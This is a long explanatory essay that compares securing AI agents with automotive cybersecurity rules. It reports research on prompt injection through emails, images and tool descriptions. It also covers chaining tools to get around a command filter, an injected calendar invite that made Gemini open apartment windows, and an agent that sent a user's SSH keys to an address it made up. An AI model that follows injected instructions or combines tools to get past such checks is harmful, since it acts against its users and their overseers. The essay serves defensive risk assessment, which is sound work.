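In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the largest theft to involve an AI tool so far. The FBI blamed North Korea, as Constantin reported in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (2026). Binance said the intrusion took months, and that a tampered software download, a fake recruitment process and Binance's internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of the engineers who worked on its wallets, according to EconoTimes' *Binance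 Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026).

The AI tool was not the only cause of the loss. Fake job offers and tampered downloads are older than AI agents and can work without any AI. A security expert interviewed for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* pointed to both the fake interviews and failures in workplace AI security. Constantin reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers also use AI to research targets and deceive people.

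People who run agents can learn more from the hijacked tool than from any other part of the theft. Binance had chosen the tool and ran it inside the company, so no check on outside suppliers would have caught it. The tool was valuable to the attackers because of what it could reach.

### Hostile text from an honest tool

An attacker may not need to control any tool, because a mail tool that works correctly will still pass the agent whatever strangers have emailed the user. In 2025 researchers reported a flaw of this kind, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email and documents. According to Qi and colleagues, a specially written email could make the assistant expose sensitive data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft has since patched the flaw.

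Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, measured how well several kinds of attack work in the same test environment. They set up agents for handling email, working with documents and monitoring cryptocurrency, and completed 2,579 runs with four models. They counted an attack as successful only if the logs showed protected data reaching the attacker or a high-impact action that used the attacker's values. This is stricter than relying on the agent's own account, which can omit tools it called.

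| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Instructions in tool descriptions | 22.6% |
| A malicious server among the agent's tools | 34.5% |
| Instructions inside an image | 38.7% |
| All runs | 31.9% |

Attacks hidden in images succeeded most often. A scanned invoice or a screenshot can carry instructions just as an email can, and Hao and Tan point out that developers often clean up or log only the text that reaches an agent directly. Even perfect checks of tool descriptions would not stop these attacks, because the host would still pass on the hostile image. The success rates come from workflows designed to contain typical developers' mistakes, so they do not predict how often an attack on an average company would work. They are still evidence against treating poisoned tool descriptions as the main danger.

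Hao and Tan also tried prompts that combined several tricks, but these did not consistently raise the success rate. Each extra step gives the attack another chance to fail.

### More permission than the task needs

Giving an agent more permissions than it needs makes the other attacks worse. A hostile email can do much more harm through an agent that can read and send mail, open files and run programs than through one that can only read mail.

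In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for ways that servers built by well-meaning developers could cause harm. They assumed an attacker who could only get an agent to call the tools these servers already offered. One server had a tool that ran commands but refused dangerous ones, and another that wrote files. Each tool seemed reasonable on its own, but an attacker could combine them by having the agent write a forbidden command into a file and then run the file. The first tool checked the command it received but not the file's contents.

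A widely used server for controlling a web browser had a similar problem. It let the agent open pages, click on them and upload files. Zha and colleagues showed that a hostile page could receive a private file from the user's computer because the upload tool accepted files unrelated to the task. The server's developer first said the problem was outside the project's security scope, but about two weeks later the project changed how it handled uploads.

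To see how common such problems are, Zha and colleagues collected 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools between April and July 2025 and analyzed their code with a program that relies partly on language models. The program produced 27,123 reports, and in 8,422 of them the harm depended on a sequence of tools. About a third of all reports concerned access control, a category that includes tools able to reach more files than they should.

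To check the reports, the researchers tried to reproduce those from a sample of 100 servers in an isolated environment. They confirmed 124 of 150, including 19 of the 20 that involved a sequence of tools. The harm never occurred when they ran only the last tool in each of those 19 sequences, so a reviewer who tested each tool separately would have missed all of them. However, the sequences came from only nine of the 100 servers, and none came from the largest servers, which produced almost a third of all reports involving sequences.

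### What the registry scans found

Registries list many more servers than people can use. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol* (2025) collected 17,630 entries from six marketplaces that year, but only 8,401 were valid projects. Li and Gao's 67,057 entries, collected from six registries in mid-2025, also include dead links and repeated listings.

Li and Gao scanned code from the four index registries and found 833 vulnerable servers. This number is most often cited as a share of 67,057, which understates the rate because the scan skipped two registries and could not extract tools from many of the servers in the rest. Among the four registries, the rate ranged from 1.2 percent on MCP Store to 4.4 percent on mcp.so.

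Kraishan scanned the official MCP registry in August 2026 and could fetch and check the code of 14,353 of its 21,643 servers. The three scans differ in what they counted and in how far manual checks confirmed their results.

| Study | What it scanned | Result | Checked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Gao | Four index registries, mid-2025 | 833 vulnerable servers | 37 of 41 were real |
| Zha and colleagues | 10,121 servers, mid-2025 | 27,123 reported flaws | 124 of 150 confirmed |
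| Kraishan | 14,353 servers, August 2026 | About 7.6% of servers with a serious weakness | 165 of 294 were real |

Kraishan's raw figure of 11.1 percent fell to 7.6 percent after a correction for false alarms. The correction doesn't account for flaws that the scanner missed, so the true share may be higher. Li and Gao's count is probably low as well, because they relied on Semgrep, a scanner that looks for known patterns in code. When Zha and colleagues ran Semgrep on their sample of 100 servers, it led to 27 confirmed flaws, while their own program led to 124.

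The hand checks also differed in strictness. Li and Gao counted a flaw as real if they could see in the code that a tool's input reached a dangerous operation unchecked, while Zha and colleagues counted it only if they could make the harm happen. Only 19 percent of Semgrep's reports met the stricter standard.

Poisoned descriptions were rare. Li and Gao found 18 servers with suspicious ones, most of them demonstrations published for teaching or research. The most common weakness in Kraishan's scan was accepting network connections without a login, at 9.6 percent before correction. As with the flaws in carmakers' websites, much of the trouble comes from mistakes web developers have long known how to avoid.

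Users have little information to help them choose a safe server. In Kraishan's data, servers with more stars on GitHub were only slightly less likely to have a serious weakness. TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You* examined 9,695 servers and found that those with a verification badge had nearly as many security issues on average as those without. A badge may confirm who published a server, but it doesn't show that the server is safe.

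Marketplaces would be a practical place to screen servers for security problems. More than two-thirds of the 6,137 server projects in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) came from three marketplaces, so a few operators could check most of what users find. But *Exposed by Design* (2026), which tested 414 live servers in July 2026, concluded that nobody consistently imposes a security check before a server goes online.

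### Where the comparison with cars holds and fails

The comparison between cars and AI agents holds for delegated authority. Drift's customers let it act in their Salesforce accounts, just as Honda let Sirius XM act on its cars. Both arrangements failed in the same way, because the receiving system recognized the service sending the request but did not check whom the service was acting for. The rules for cars make the carmaker responsible for this even when a supplier runs the server. It is reasonable to ask whether the developer of a host application should be similarly responsible for its connections.

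Aftermarket car devices are a second close parallel to agent tools. A driver who plugs in a cheap dongle and a user who installs an unknown tool server both connect a third-party product to a system that trusts whatever is inside it. Neither the carmaker nor the host's developer chose the product.

The comparison with cars fails because text can change what a model does. Researchers used a related attack on a car in 2011, breaking in through a doctored music file that the car should have treated only as data. But that attack depended on a programming error in the player, so an engineer could fix the error and show that the file no longer worked. A model that reads an email and acts on it is doing what its developers built it to do. They can train it to refuse more often, as Claude's results suggest, but the next attacker can word the request differently.

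This limits how well carmakers' usual remedies could protect agents. A proper ownership check would have stopped the attacks on Kia, but it would not stop an attack through a malicious invoice in the authorized user's email.

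## Rating the risk of each outside connection

The developer of a host application can decide which connections are too dangerous to allow, even though it cannot stop every hostile email. Carmakers make similar decisions about dealer websites, phone apps and diagnostic ports. R155 requires them to assess the risks first but does not prescribe a method. They usually use threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), from ISO/SAE 21434. It gives each threat a risk value from 1 to 5, based on the damage an attack could do and the effort it would take.

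### From asset to treatment

*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) lists the steps of the assessment. The attack on Kia's dealer portal can illustrate them, though the analysis is not Kia's.

The first step identifies assets, the parts or data worth protecting, which here means the remote unlock command that only the owner should be able to send. A damage scenario describes the harm, such as a thief opening the car. A threat scenario describes how the asset loses its protection, such as the car accepting an unlock command from someone else. An attack path is the series of steps that makes this possible, in this case registering as a dealer, replacing the owner's email address and sending the command. Using a stolen password would be a second path to the same result.

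Assessors then rate impact and feasibility separately. They rate the impact of each damage scenario as negligible, moderate, major or severe in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. This rating depends only on the consequences, not on how ingenious the technique is. They rate the feasibility of each attack path from very low to high, based on how easy the attack is. If several paths lead to the same threat, the standard suggests using the rating of the easiest, so blocking a difficult path does not lower the risk while an easy one stays open.

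The company combines impact and feasibility into a risk value, then chooses a treatment. It can avoid the risk by removing its source, reduce it with protections, share it through contracts or insurance, or accept it. If it shares the risk, or accepts it because of an assumption, it records its reasons so it can later check whether they still hold.

### Points for difficulty

ISO/SAE 21434 offers three example methods for rating feasibility. In the attack-potential method, assessors give points for five things an attack requires and add them up:

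attack potential = time + expertise + knowledge + window of opportunity + equipment

More points mean a harder attack.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
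| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialized 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made types 9 |

Elapsed time includes both finding the weakness and exploiting it. The window of opportunity reflects how much access the attacker can get to the target, and for how long.

*Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) reproduces the same points and thresholds as Breier and Hou, along with the standard's example matrix for turning the result into a risk value:

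| Impact | 25 points or more: very low feasibility | 20–24: low | 14–19: medium | 0–13: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The other two methods need less judgment. The first rates attacks only by where the attacker must be, so any attack over a network is rated high and any attack that needs physical access is rated very low. The second multiplies scores for the attacker's position, the complexity of the attack, the privileges it needs and whether a user has to do something. The first method would be of little use for agents, because attacks through hostile emails and remote tool servers all come over a network and would get the same rating.

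### Threats that carmakers must consider

Even careful scoring misses threats that nobody thought of, so Annex 5, Part A of UNECE's R155 lists 30 threats under seven headings, with examples of each. The manufacturer must consider all of them and any other relevant risk. If it leaves one out, the authority must refuse approval.

Manufacturers must consider at least the threats on the list, which does not set scores. A manufacturer may decide that a listed threat poses little risk to its design, but it has to document the assessment behind that decision. Other parts of the annex prescribe protections. Four rows cover kinds of outside connection that agents also have. The agent examples in this table are inferences from the analogy.

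| Row | Threat to vehicles | Similar case among agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attackers use back-end servers to attack a vehicle or extract data | Thieves use tokens stolen from Drift to copy Salesforce records |
| 15 | A legitimate person unwittingly helps an attacker | A user installs the password-stealing program that an OpenClaw skill lists as a requirement |
| 17 | Attackers use third-party software hosted on the vehicle | The postmark-mcp package copies a user's emails |
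| 18 | Attackers use devices plugged into the vehicle's ports | A user connects the agent to an unknown remote tool server |

Row 1 lists privilege abuse by staff and SQL attacks as examples, so it covers both the excessive access at Subaru and the faulty login page at Spireon. Row 17 covers badly secured applications as well as malicious ones. A similar row for agents would therefore include the browser tool that uploaded files unrelated to its task.

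Prompt injection does not fit any row in R155's list well. A model that follows instructions in a hostile email resembles the tricked person in row 15, but that row comes under "unintended human actions" and its examples are owners, operators and maintenance engineers. Rows 6 and 11 cover untrusted information and malicious messages, but R155's main remedy for those is to verify that a message is authentic, and an authentic email can still be hostile. A list for agents would need a separate row for text that a model might follow as instructions.

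Such a list could build on the security risks for AI agents listed by OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance and that R155 already cites for example protections. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (Eslami and Yu, 2025) applies OWASP's fifteen risks, which include memory poisoning and unsafe tool calls, to AI agents inside cars. Unlike Annex 5, the OWASP list is only guidance, so a host developer can ignore it without losing permission to sell its products.

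### Scoring an agent that reads mail and makes payments

The office manager's agent, which reads incoming mail and can pay invoices, shows how the scoring would work. All the scores below are illustrative.

The asset is the integrity of the payment order. In the damage scenario, the company sends a large sum to a thief. The attack path starts with an email containing hidden instructions. The model reads it and calls the payment tool with the thief's account number, and the manager approves the payment without checking it.

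*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) provides some evidence for the feasibility score. It adapts the vehicle method to Google's Gemini assistants and covers 14 threats, most of them demonstrated with calendar invitations or emails. It rates nearly all of these attacks as taking a proficient attacker less than a day to prepare, with an ordinary laptop and the victim's email address. On the vehicle scale, those levels add up to 6 points. The payment attack gets one more point for time, because the thief may need a few days to find wording that works. It gets another for opportunity, because it works only when the agent reads mail while the payment tool is connected.

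| | Agent can pay | No payment tool: agent gives a false summary | No payment tool: manager pays the thief by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expertise | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 8 | 17 |
| Feasibility | High | High | Medium |
| Impact | Major | Moderate | Major |
| Risk value | 4 | 3 | 3 |

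With the payment tool connected, the risk value is 4. It would be 5 if the loss could ruin the company, because the impact would then be severe.

Removing the payment tool lowers the risk value to 3 because it reduces the impact. The agent can no longer send money, and the worst it can do directly is mislead the manager about what is in the inbox. The feasibility score stays at 8 because the same email can fool the model just as easily.

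The thief might still get the money if the manager copies a false account number from the agent's summary and pays by hand. This attack depends on a person's mistake, which none of the five factors measures. Nassi and colleagues added a sixth factor for it, while the table accounts for it by rating the window of opportunity "difficult". An assessor who chose "moderate" would get 11 points, high feasibility and a risk value of 4, the same risk value as before the payment tool was removed. Breier and Hou cite industry critics who found that analysts differ widely in how they understand the window of opportunity.

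The thief could also skip the agent and email the manager a false invoice. Under Breier and Hou's rule, an attack path adds no risk while another path is open that does at least as much damage and is no harder on any factor. By this rule, the last column of the table describes ordinary invoice fraud and is of little use for judging the agent. But the rule may understate the danger here, because people may trust their own assistant more than a stranger's email. Nassi and colleagues make this point about phishing links that an assistant displays.

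### Ratings that go out of date

An attack's feasibility rating can change even if the product does not. Breier and Hou give the example of using electromagnetic pulses to bypass a control unit's check of its software. The first attacker may need up to six months, and the attack scores 27 points, which means very low feasibility. Once that attacker publishes the method, someone else can repeat it within a week. The score then drops to 11, which means high feasibility, and if the impact is major, the risk value rises from 1 to 4.

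AI could have the same effect without anyone publishing a method. If an AI system cut six months of work to a week, the points for elapsed time would fall from 17 to 1. An attack that scored 25 would then score 9, and its feasibility rating would rise from very low to high.

*SoK* (2026), a review of AI's effect on the security of critical infrastructure, finds that advanced models already lower the expertise attackers need and speed up work such as reconnaissance and adapting exploits. Attackers still need access to the target and the judgment to check their results. *GARAGE* (2026) tested whether language models could work out four real attacks on cars after researchers removed all direct knowledge of those attacks from the reference material. The commercial models scored 59 out of 100 on average. Experts still had to check whether each proposed attack was feasible, although newer models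 may need less help.

Defenses for agents often rely on skilled attackers being rare. Nassi and colleagues rated 10 of their 14 threats as high risk or worse. (They give the share as 73 percent, but 10 of 14 is 71 percent.) When they rated the threats again, assuming the assistant had defenses such as checks on tool inputs and extra user confirmations, none was above medium.

The second rating was the researchers' judgment, since they did not attack an assistant with all these defenses in place. They assumed that an attacker would need expert knowledge of AI, a cluster of powerful processors, details of the defenses and months of preparation. They scored each of six factors from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks, and took the average. With the defenses, the average was 1.17, just under the 1.2 threshold where an attack stops being "unlikely". If AI made a proficient attacker as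 capable as an expert, the average would rise to 1.33. All six threats that had fallen to medium, including theft of emails, would then rate as high.

One way to avoid the problem is to leave feasibility unrated. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026), which applies the vehicle method to energy storage systems, rates every threat by its impact alone. It describes this as the conservative choice but also a limitation. A developer using this approach would protect the payment tool however hard the attack seemed, but could not distinguish an attack that takes one email from one that takes a laboratory.

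Alternatively, assessors could keep the feasibility rating and revise it as models improve. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates how much access to a particular language model would raise an attacker's chance of success at each step. Assessors could repeat such estimates when a stronger model comes out.

R155 already requires this kind of revision. A manufacturer must have processes for keeping its risk assessment current and for checking whether its protections still work against new threats, so an outdated rating is a failure to follow the rule. What should prompt a new assessment is still an open question. Breier and Hou would reopen a decision when the design or the likely attackers change, or when someone publishes an attack on a similar component. For an agent, the equivalent events would include a new tool, a changed tool description and a different model.

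These events could happen every week, too often for experts to start over each time, but automation could help. The system in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) scores each attack method on the same five factors as the vehicle standard.

### Tools that are safe on their own

A mail reader that cannot act and a payment tool that never receives text from strangers would each get a low rating for this attack. The risk value is 4 only when one agent has both tools. Zha and colleagues found the same problem in real tool servers.

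Nassi and colleagues found a similar weakness in Gemini, where separate agents handle the calendar and the home. To keep these agents apart, Google gave each its own private context and let only a central model start another agent. But the calendar agent's output went back to the central model, so a calendar invitation could carry instructions to it. Instructions sent this way made the assistant open the apartment's windows when the user later thanked it.

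The vehicle method can handle such cases because an attack path can run through any number of components. R155 also requires the manufacturer to consider how a vehicle's parts interact with each other and with external systems. A carmaker that assessed its dealer website and unlock service separately would not meet this requirement.

The requirement is harder to meet for agents because tools can be combined in so many ways. An agent with 20 tools has 380 ordered pairs of tools and 6,840 sequences of three different tools. A carmaker knows which systems it designed to work together, but an agent's user may combine tools whose developers never expected them to be used together. The host's developer may also not know what happens inside each server. Carmakers have some of this trouble too because, as Oberti and colleagues note, companies in the vehicle supply chain do not share their risk assessments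 consistently.

Sorting tools into a few classes would make the task manageable. A host could record which tools bring in text from strangers and which take actions that are hard to undo, then treat any agent with both kinds as having the attack path in the payment example. A carmaker can do most of this work before sale, but a host's developer would have to build the check into the product so that it runs automatically whenever the user adds a tool.

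Classes would not solve the problem of unpredictable models. Eslami and Yu point out that the vehicle standards assume components with well-defined behavior. A language model may refuse the instructions in a hostile email one day and follow them in a nearly identical email the next. If each email has a 5 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 50 emails has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A test in which the model refuses 95 percent of attacks is therefore a poor reason to lower the feasibility rating, unless something else limits how often the attacker can try.

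## Limiting what connected software can do

Developers can limit the damage a model does when it obeys a hostile instruction, even if they cannot make it refuse every one. Carmakers have worked on a similar problem since researchers showed that an attacker could reach the brakes through one hacked component. They split the car's internal network into parts, filtered the messages between them and confined outside apps to restricted environments. R155 requires some of these measures. Agent developers have begun to build equivalents, and recent tests measure how many ordinary tasks these protections prevent an agent from finishing.

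### One channel for every sender

Bosch released CAN in 1986, partly to reduce the wiring between control units. All the units on a bus share two wires, and each one receives every message. Each message starts with an identifier that usually only one unit sends, according to *SoK: Kicking CAN Down the Road*, a review of CAN security by Serag, Tang and colleagues (2025). The basic protocol does not enforce this, so a hacked radio can pose as the brake controller. An attacker can also record a genuine message and resend it later, because CAN does not check whether a message is new, according to *Deterministic Runtime-Adaptive CAN Routing Diversity for Replay Attack Mitigation* (2026).

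A model's context has a similar weakness. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the host marks each part of the conversation as coming from the developer, the user, the model or a tool, but then joins the parts into a single string. In that string, the marks are only more text for the model to interpret.

Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and post a report to a named GitHub repository. Hidden text in one PDF names a different repository. The PDF should affect what is in the tables, but nothing stops it from also affecting where the report goes. Even without an attacker, the report can go to the wrong place if the model mistakes a table heading for the repository's name.

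A control unit on a basic CAN bus has no way to identify who sent a message, so engineers had to add proof of origin. A host, however, already has information about where each piece of text came from, and that information is lost only when the model blends the pieces into an answer. The host's developer therefore mainly has to preserve it.

### Gateways and authenticated messages

Carmakers put the units that connect to the outside, such as telematics and entertainment, on a different network from the brakes and steering. The gateway between the networks can hold a list of the messages allowed in each direction, so that it passes an unlock request from the telematics unit but blocks a brake command from the same unit. One insecure connection between the networks can defeat this separation. In the Jeep, that connection was a chip that accepted unsigned software. A gateway also passes allowed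 messages even when they are malicious, so a hijacked telematics unit can still unlock the doors.

Secure Onboard Communication (SecOC), from the industry partnership AUTOSAR, adds the missing proof of origin. The sending and receiving units share a secret key. The sender uses the key to calculate a short code from the message and a counter, then attaches the code to the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the code is wrong or the counter is old. To provide this protection, SecOC must run on all the units that communicate this way, according to *CINNAMON* (2021).

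A basic CAN message carries at most 64 bits of data, too few for a full-sized authentication code, as *Cumulative Message Authentication Codes for Resource-Constrained IoT Networks* (2020) explains. Engineers can shorten the code, but a shorter code is easier to guess. With a 24-bit code, for example, a random guess has one chance in about 16.8 million of being right, and the code still takes up more than a third of the 64 bits.

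Any unit that holds a shared key can produce a valid code, so the code proves only that some member of the group sent the message. Public-key signatures would identify the individual sender, but they take too much computation for the small processors in cars to sign every real-time message, according to *Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* (2025).

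Newer vehicle networks have more room for authentication, but replacing CAN would not remove most of its problems. Serag's team reviewed 150 papers and examined three newer networks. They concluded that most causes of CAN's insecurity come from sharing one channel or from the way vehicles work, and that the newer networks have them too. Of the papers that proposed defenses, 88 mainly addressed forged or altered messages and only five addressed attacks that block traffic, even though the team found that blocking attacks were the most likely to be easy to repeat and to lack an effective defense.

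R155 is less strict about messages inside the vehicle than its reputation suggests. Annex 5 requires a vehicle to verify the authenticity and integrity of messages it receives, but for malicious messages on the internal CAN bus, it lists only detection measures that "should be considered". A carmaker may still need authentication inside the car if its risk assessment shows that detection isn't enough.

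### What R155 requires for outside software

Paragraph 7.3.5 of R155 covers software from other companies. If a vehicle has a dedicated environment for storing and running aftermarket software, services, applications or data, the manufacturer must take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to secure it. Under paragraph 5.1.3(c), the authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not done so. The application for approval must include documents describing the protection.

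Three of the mitigations in Annex 5 cover outside connections:

| Mitigation | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| M20 | Apply security controls to systems with remote access, such as telematics and remote keys |
| M21 | Assess the security of software, authenticate it and protect it from alteration; limit the risk from third-party software |
| M22 | Apply security controls to external interfaces, such as USB and diagnostic ports |

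M21 covers third-party software that is "intended or foreseeable" on the vehicle, so a carmaker can still be responsible for an app it did not choose. The same wording would suit host applications, because a developer that lets users connect any tool server can foresee that some of them will connect a malicious one.

None of these provisions mentions sandboxes, permissions or any other particular design. If a listed mitigation does not suit the risk, the manufacturer must use another that does. This flexibility keeps the rule from going out of date, but it leaves the approval authority to decide what is proportionate.

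The closest equivalent for agents may be Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which covers the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that any standard for applying this article to agents must address how the system as a whole limits privileges, and they treat limits enforced outside the model as a matter of compliance. The relevant standard, prEN 18282, was still a working draft when they wrote. Many agents would also fall outside it because they are not high-risk. In the paper's table of common agent types, a finance agent is high-risk only if it assesses creditworthiness, so one that only pays invoices would probably not be covered.

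### Hostile apps on Volvo's test equipment

In *On the Road with Third-Party Apps* (2019), Eriksson, Groth and Sabelfeld tested whether protections designed for phones were good enough for cars. They studied Android Automotive, a version of Android that runs on the car's own infotainment unit. No third-party apps for it were publicly available yet, so the researchers wrote hostile ones and ran them on Volvo's emulators and physical test beds. The test beds had the infotainment unit but not the rest of the car.

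Android keeps apps apart from one another and makes them request permission for sensitive functions. The hostile apps could still do harm through functions that Android left open, without breaking into the car's internal network. One app, which needed no permission, set the volume to maximum and raised it again whenever the driver turned it down, even with the steering wheel buttons. Two others overloaded the infotainment unit until it became unusable, which can leave a driver without navigation on the road.

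The remaining attacks took private data. An app without internet permission could send out recorded sound by getting another app, such as the music player, to open a web address containing the data. Two apps could also pool their permissions, one reading private data and the other sending it out. Zha and colleagues later found the same kind of combination in tool servers.

The Chalmers researchers proposed finer permissions, such as access to location only at the city level, and limits on how often an app can make requests. For voice commands, they wanted the operating system to listen and pass an app only the sentences containing keywords it had registered. A restaurant finder could then take spoken requests without access to the microphone.

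The researchers also wanted app stores to check code before publication, and built a scanner called AutoTame that flags risky uses of car functions. They tried it on Spotify, the only third-party app on Volvo's equipment, and found code that set the volume to maximum. They do not report that Spotify misused this code, and a scanner often cannot determine what such code is for.

The study describes Android 8, and the platform has changed since. Android 12, released in 2021, lets users give an app only their approximate location. Google also restricts which kinds of apps can run while the car is moving and reviews car apps for driver distraction. These changes follow the researchers' proposed approach of giving an app the result it needs instead of the whole function.

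### Moving permissions outside the model

Telling a model what it may not do is a weak restriction, because the model may follow contrary instructions in a hostile email. Stronger designs put ordinary software between the model and its tools to check each call the model proposes, and instructions in an email cannot override those checks. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes several versions of this approach, including tracking where information flows, enforcing written policies and isolating the part of the agent that plans.

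Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a system that labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Anything the agent produces from several pieces gets the strictest combination of their labels, so a summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read the other, only Ben and Carla may receive the summary. Before any consequential action, FIDES checks that the agent chose it using only trusted data. For calls that send data out, it can instead check that every recipient may read the data.

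A simple version of this would be nearly useless for office work, since reading a single outside email would make everything the agent did afterward untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the planning model. It stores the email under a placeholder name, which the planning model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. If the plan depends on something in the email, a second model with no access to tools reads it and answers in a fixed format, such as a date. The fixed format limits what passes between the two models, much as a gateway limits what passes between a car's separate networks.

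*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach closer to message authentication. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request, but no outside content, and decides which sources may supply each sensitive value, such as the recipient of a payment. While the agent works, ordinary software records where each piece of text came from. When the agent proposes a payment, the account number must appear in an allowed source, which can be the request itself, a message from an authenticated sender the user named, or the user's own records. Rewording a hostile email cannot change the result for a given account number, because the check never interprets the email.

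In the office manager's invoice example, ROPE would block a thief's account number hidden in an attachment. It would also block a new supplier's real account number if it appeared only in the attachment, and the manager would have to type it in. If the manager had named the supplier as a source, a number in the supplier's authenticated email would pass, even if a thief had broken into the supplier's mailbox.

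Permissions can also expire. Zheng and colleagues designed a system, IntentCap, that issues a permission for one task. In the GitHub example, the permission would allow one report in the repository the user named and would expire after that use. This prevents reuse much as SecOC's counter does. The tokens stolen from Drift, by contrast, worked until Salesloft and Salesforce revoked them. Shorter-lived tokens would have given the thieves less time, but Drift needed continuing access, so some system would have had to keep renewing them, and the thieves might have attacked that system instead.

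In early results, IntentCap accepted no unsafe actions among 3,746 security-related events replayed from existing tests. When its checker was changed to treat all sources as equally trusted, it accepted 94 percent of the events it should have denied. IntentCap has not yet been tested from start to finish against live attacks.

### The cost in unfinished tasks

Each of these checks can also stop legitimate work. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier designs of this kind cut the share of tasks an agent completed on AgentDojo, a standard test, by up to 30 percent.

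Ma and colleagues compared ROPE with 11 other defenses on a harder test, AgentDyn. Its 60 tasks involve code repositories, shopping and daily life, and often require an agent to change its plan as it learns more. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini when nobody was attacking:

| Defense | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| ROPE | 36.7% |
| DRIFT | 18.3% |
| PFI | 15.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% |
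| CaMeL | 0% |

ROPE reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 49.6 percent, with no defense, to 0.3 percent. However, it also prevented the agent from finishing six of the 28 tasks it could finish undefended.

The other systems lost more because they restricted the agent more bluntly. DRIFT plans from the user's request alone, so it tends to refuse steps that the agent discovers later. PFI hides outside information from the planning model, which once caused a leak. The agent couldn't see a recipient's email address, so it made one up and sent that address the user's SSH keys, which are used to log in to other computers.

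An automated attacker then kept rewording its instructions to beat each defense. The attack success rate against DRIFT on the model Qwen3-235B rose from 7.1 to 28.5 percent, while ROPE's results hardly changed. This is the best reason to check where a value came from rather than judge whether the agent's behavior looks right.

The percentages will not hold for current models, which are well ahead of the four compared and would probably finish more tasks and resist more attacks even without a defense. ROPE's guarantee also covers only the origin of a value. An attacker might still steer the agent toward the wrong one of several permitted recipients, or influence text that the user left the agent to write.

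FIDES and ROPE both assume that the tools are trustworthy, so neither would have caught the hidden copies that postmark-mcp sent. A sandbox that let the server contact only Postmark would have failed too, because the copies went out through Postmark along with the originals. A host's main defense against a malicious tool is to limit which data the tool receives.

### Asking a person

Many agents ask the user to approve any action with consequences. For example, GitHub Copilot Chat in the code editor Visual Studio Code can read information without approval but needs it for other tool calls. Frequent requests lead to the approval fatigue that Huang and colleagues describe, so a good design asks only when the user's answer matters.

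Kolluri and colleagues, also at Microsoft, measured this by counting how many tasks an agent could finish without asking anyone. They compared four designs using OpenAI's o3-mini model on AgentDojo:

| Design | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Labels and automatic checks | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

Prudentia, the researchers' own system, builds on FIDES and makes the planning model aware of the security rules so that it can look for a plan that doesn't break them. With a different model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2 percent versus 75.7 percent).

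Prudentia can also prompt the user to approve a source once. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can mark the email as trusted instead of approving ten separate actions. This saves effort but makes a careless approval riskier, because a user who misses a hidden instruction approves it along with the rest. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the approval screen to future work, although much of the protection depends on what it shows.

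By default, ROPE blocks irreversible actions, such as deleting a repository, unless the user's original request names the target. The user therefore decides before the agent has read anything an attacker wrote. This seems safer than a pop-up in the middle of a task, but it works only when the user knows in advance what the task will require.

### Who gets to connect

A gateway that blocks attackers can also block independent garages, which use the diagnostic port to clear fault codes and set up new parts. After the Jeep attack, Fiat Chrysler added a gateway that accepted many diagnostic commands only from registered users whose equipment was connected to the company's server. The garage chain A.T.U. and the windshield repairer Carglass sued, and in October 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that carmakers may not add their own conditions to those that EU law sets for independent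 repairers' access.

Massachusetts voters approved a law in 2020 that gave owners and independent garages access to data that cars send over the mobile network. In June 2023 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, told carmakers that federal law overrode the state law, because attackers could use open remote access to control vehicles. Two months later the agency accepted a compromise in which garages could connect by short-range wireless, which would prevent access from far away.

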